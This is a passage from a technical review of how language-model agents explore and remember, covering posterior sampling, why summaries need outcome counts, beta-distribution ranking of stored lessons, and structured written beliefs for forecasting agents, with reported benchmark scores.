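With $p = 0.5$ and many results, this variance is nearly the same as the posterior's, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. After the seven trials, a random half of the results puts B ahead about 9 percent of the time and level with A one time in eight. An agent that chose greedily from such selections would explore roughly as much as posterior sampling does. But it would need the individual results, or at least the counts to reconstruct them, because it can't draw a random half of a summary that says only "A works better than B".

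Arumugam and Griffiths found that the agent did worse in the three-digit code game when it kept fewer episodes. This is not surprising, because the game's feedback has no noise. Each attempt rules out some codes for good, so an agent that can't see an old attempt may waste a turn on a code it has already excluded. The method did better on classification tasks from finance and medicine, where Monea and colleagues got competitive results, according to Berdica and colleagues.

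A developer can also force the agent to try each arm now and then. The theorem on forced exploration showed that this works only if the results can change the agent's belief, so the summary still needs counts or some other way to give new results the right weight.

### Beliefs about memories and forecasts

Some systems store an explicit belief for a different purpose. In *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to decide which lessons from past tasks to use in a new one. Xu and colleagues object to ranking lessons by success rate alone, because a lesson that helped in its only use then ranks above one that helped in 97 of 100 uses. Posterior sampling with uniform priors would rank the first lesson higher only about 8 percent of the time. In this case, without the counts, the agent trusts a lucky result too much.

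The system represents the value of each lesson as a beta distribution and samples from it. It combines the sampled value with a measure of how similar the lesson is to the task, and uses up to three of six candidate lessons. Across five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, the agent averaged 53.4 percent with one model and 54.6 percent with another, compared with 49.5 and 52.1 percent for the best competing memory systems.

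Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues ranked lessons only by similarity to the task, but these results don't test posterior sampling because the study did not compare random draws with the mean of the same distribution. A trained network predicts the distribution's two parameters from the texts of the task and the lesson, not from counts, and part of its training objective penalizes wide distributions regardless of the evidence. A narrow distribution might therefore reflect this training more than a long record of use.

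*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an agent a written belief while it searches the web to answer questions about future events. The belief contains a probability, a separate level of confidence, the evidence on each side and a list of open questions. Recording confidence separately is useful in the same way as a count, because an estimate of 50 percent can come from balanced evidence or from no evidence at all.

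Murphy scored the forecasts on an index from 0 to 100, where always guessing 50 percent earns 50 points. When the agent also kept its full history, adding the belief raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It had no clear effect for GPT-5.4, whose score dropped by 0.4 points. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a memory of only the latest belief and search result scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the full history, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero.

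So a structured belief can replace an agent's history without an obvious loss, at least for forecasting. Murphy did not measure whether it changed how widely the agent searched. For both Gemini models, forecasts varied less between runs on the same market question when the agent used the belief. That stability is useful in forecasting, but it could equally come from runs that all follow the same line of search.

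### Changing only the counts

None of these experiments measures regret for two summaries that differ only in whether they include the counts. Singh and colleagues changed the labels and measured completed games. Berdica and colleagues measured regret, but they changed both what the model had to produce and how the program used it. In Arumugam and Griffiths' bandit, every version of the record included the counts. The earlier experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues compared a table with counts to a log, and a reader can recover the counts from either.

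An agent doesn't carry counts forward by default, so designers have to plan for them. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* points out that an agent exploring on the basis of counts has to receive them as text, update them and pass them on at every step. GPT-4o did all of this in the bandit and still explored too little in many runs at ordinary temperatures. Finding out whether its regret would have been worse without the counts would require testing the same agent without them.
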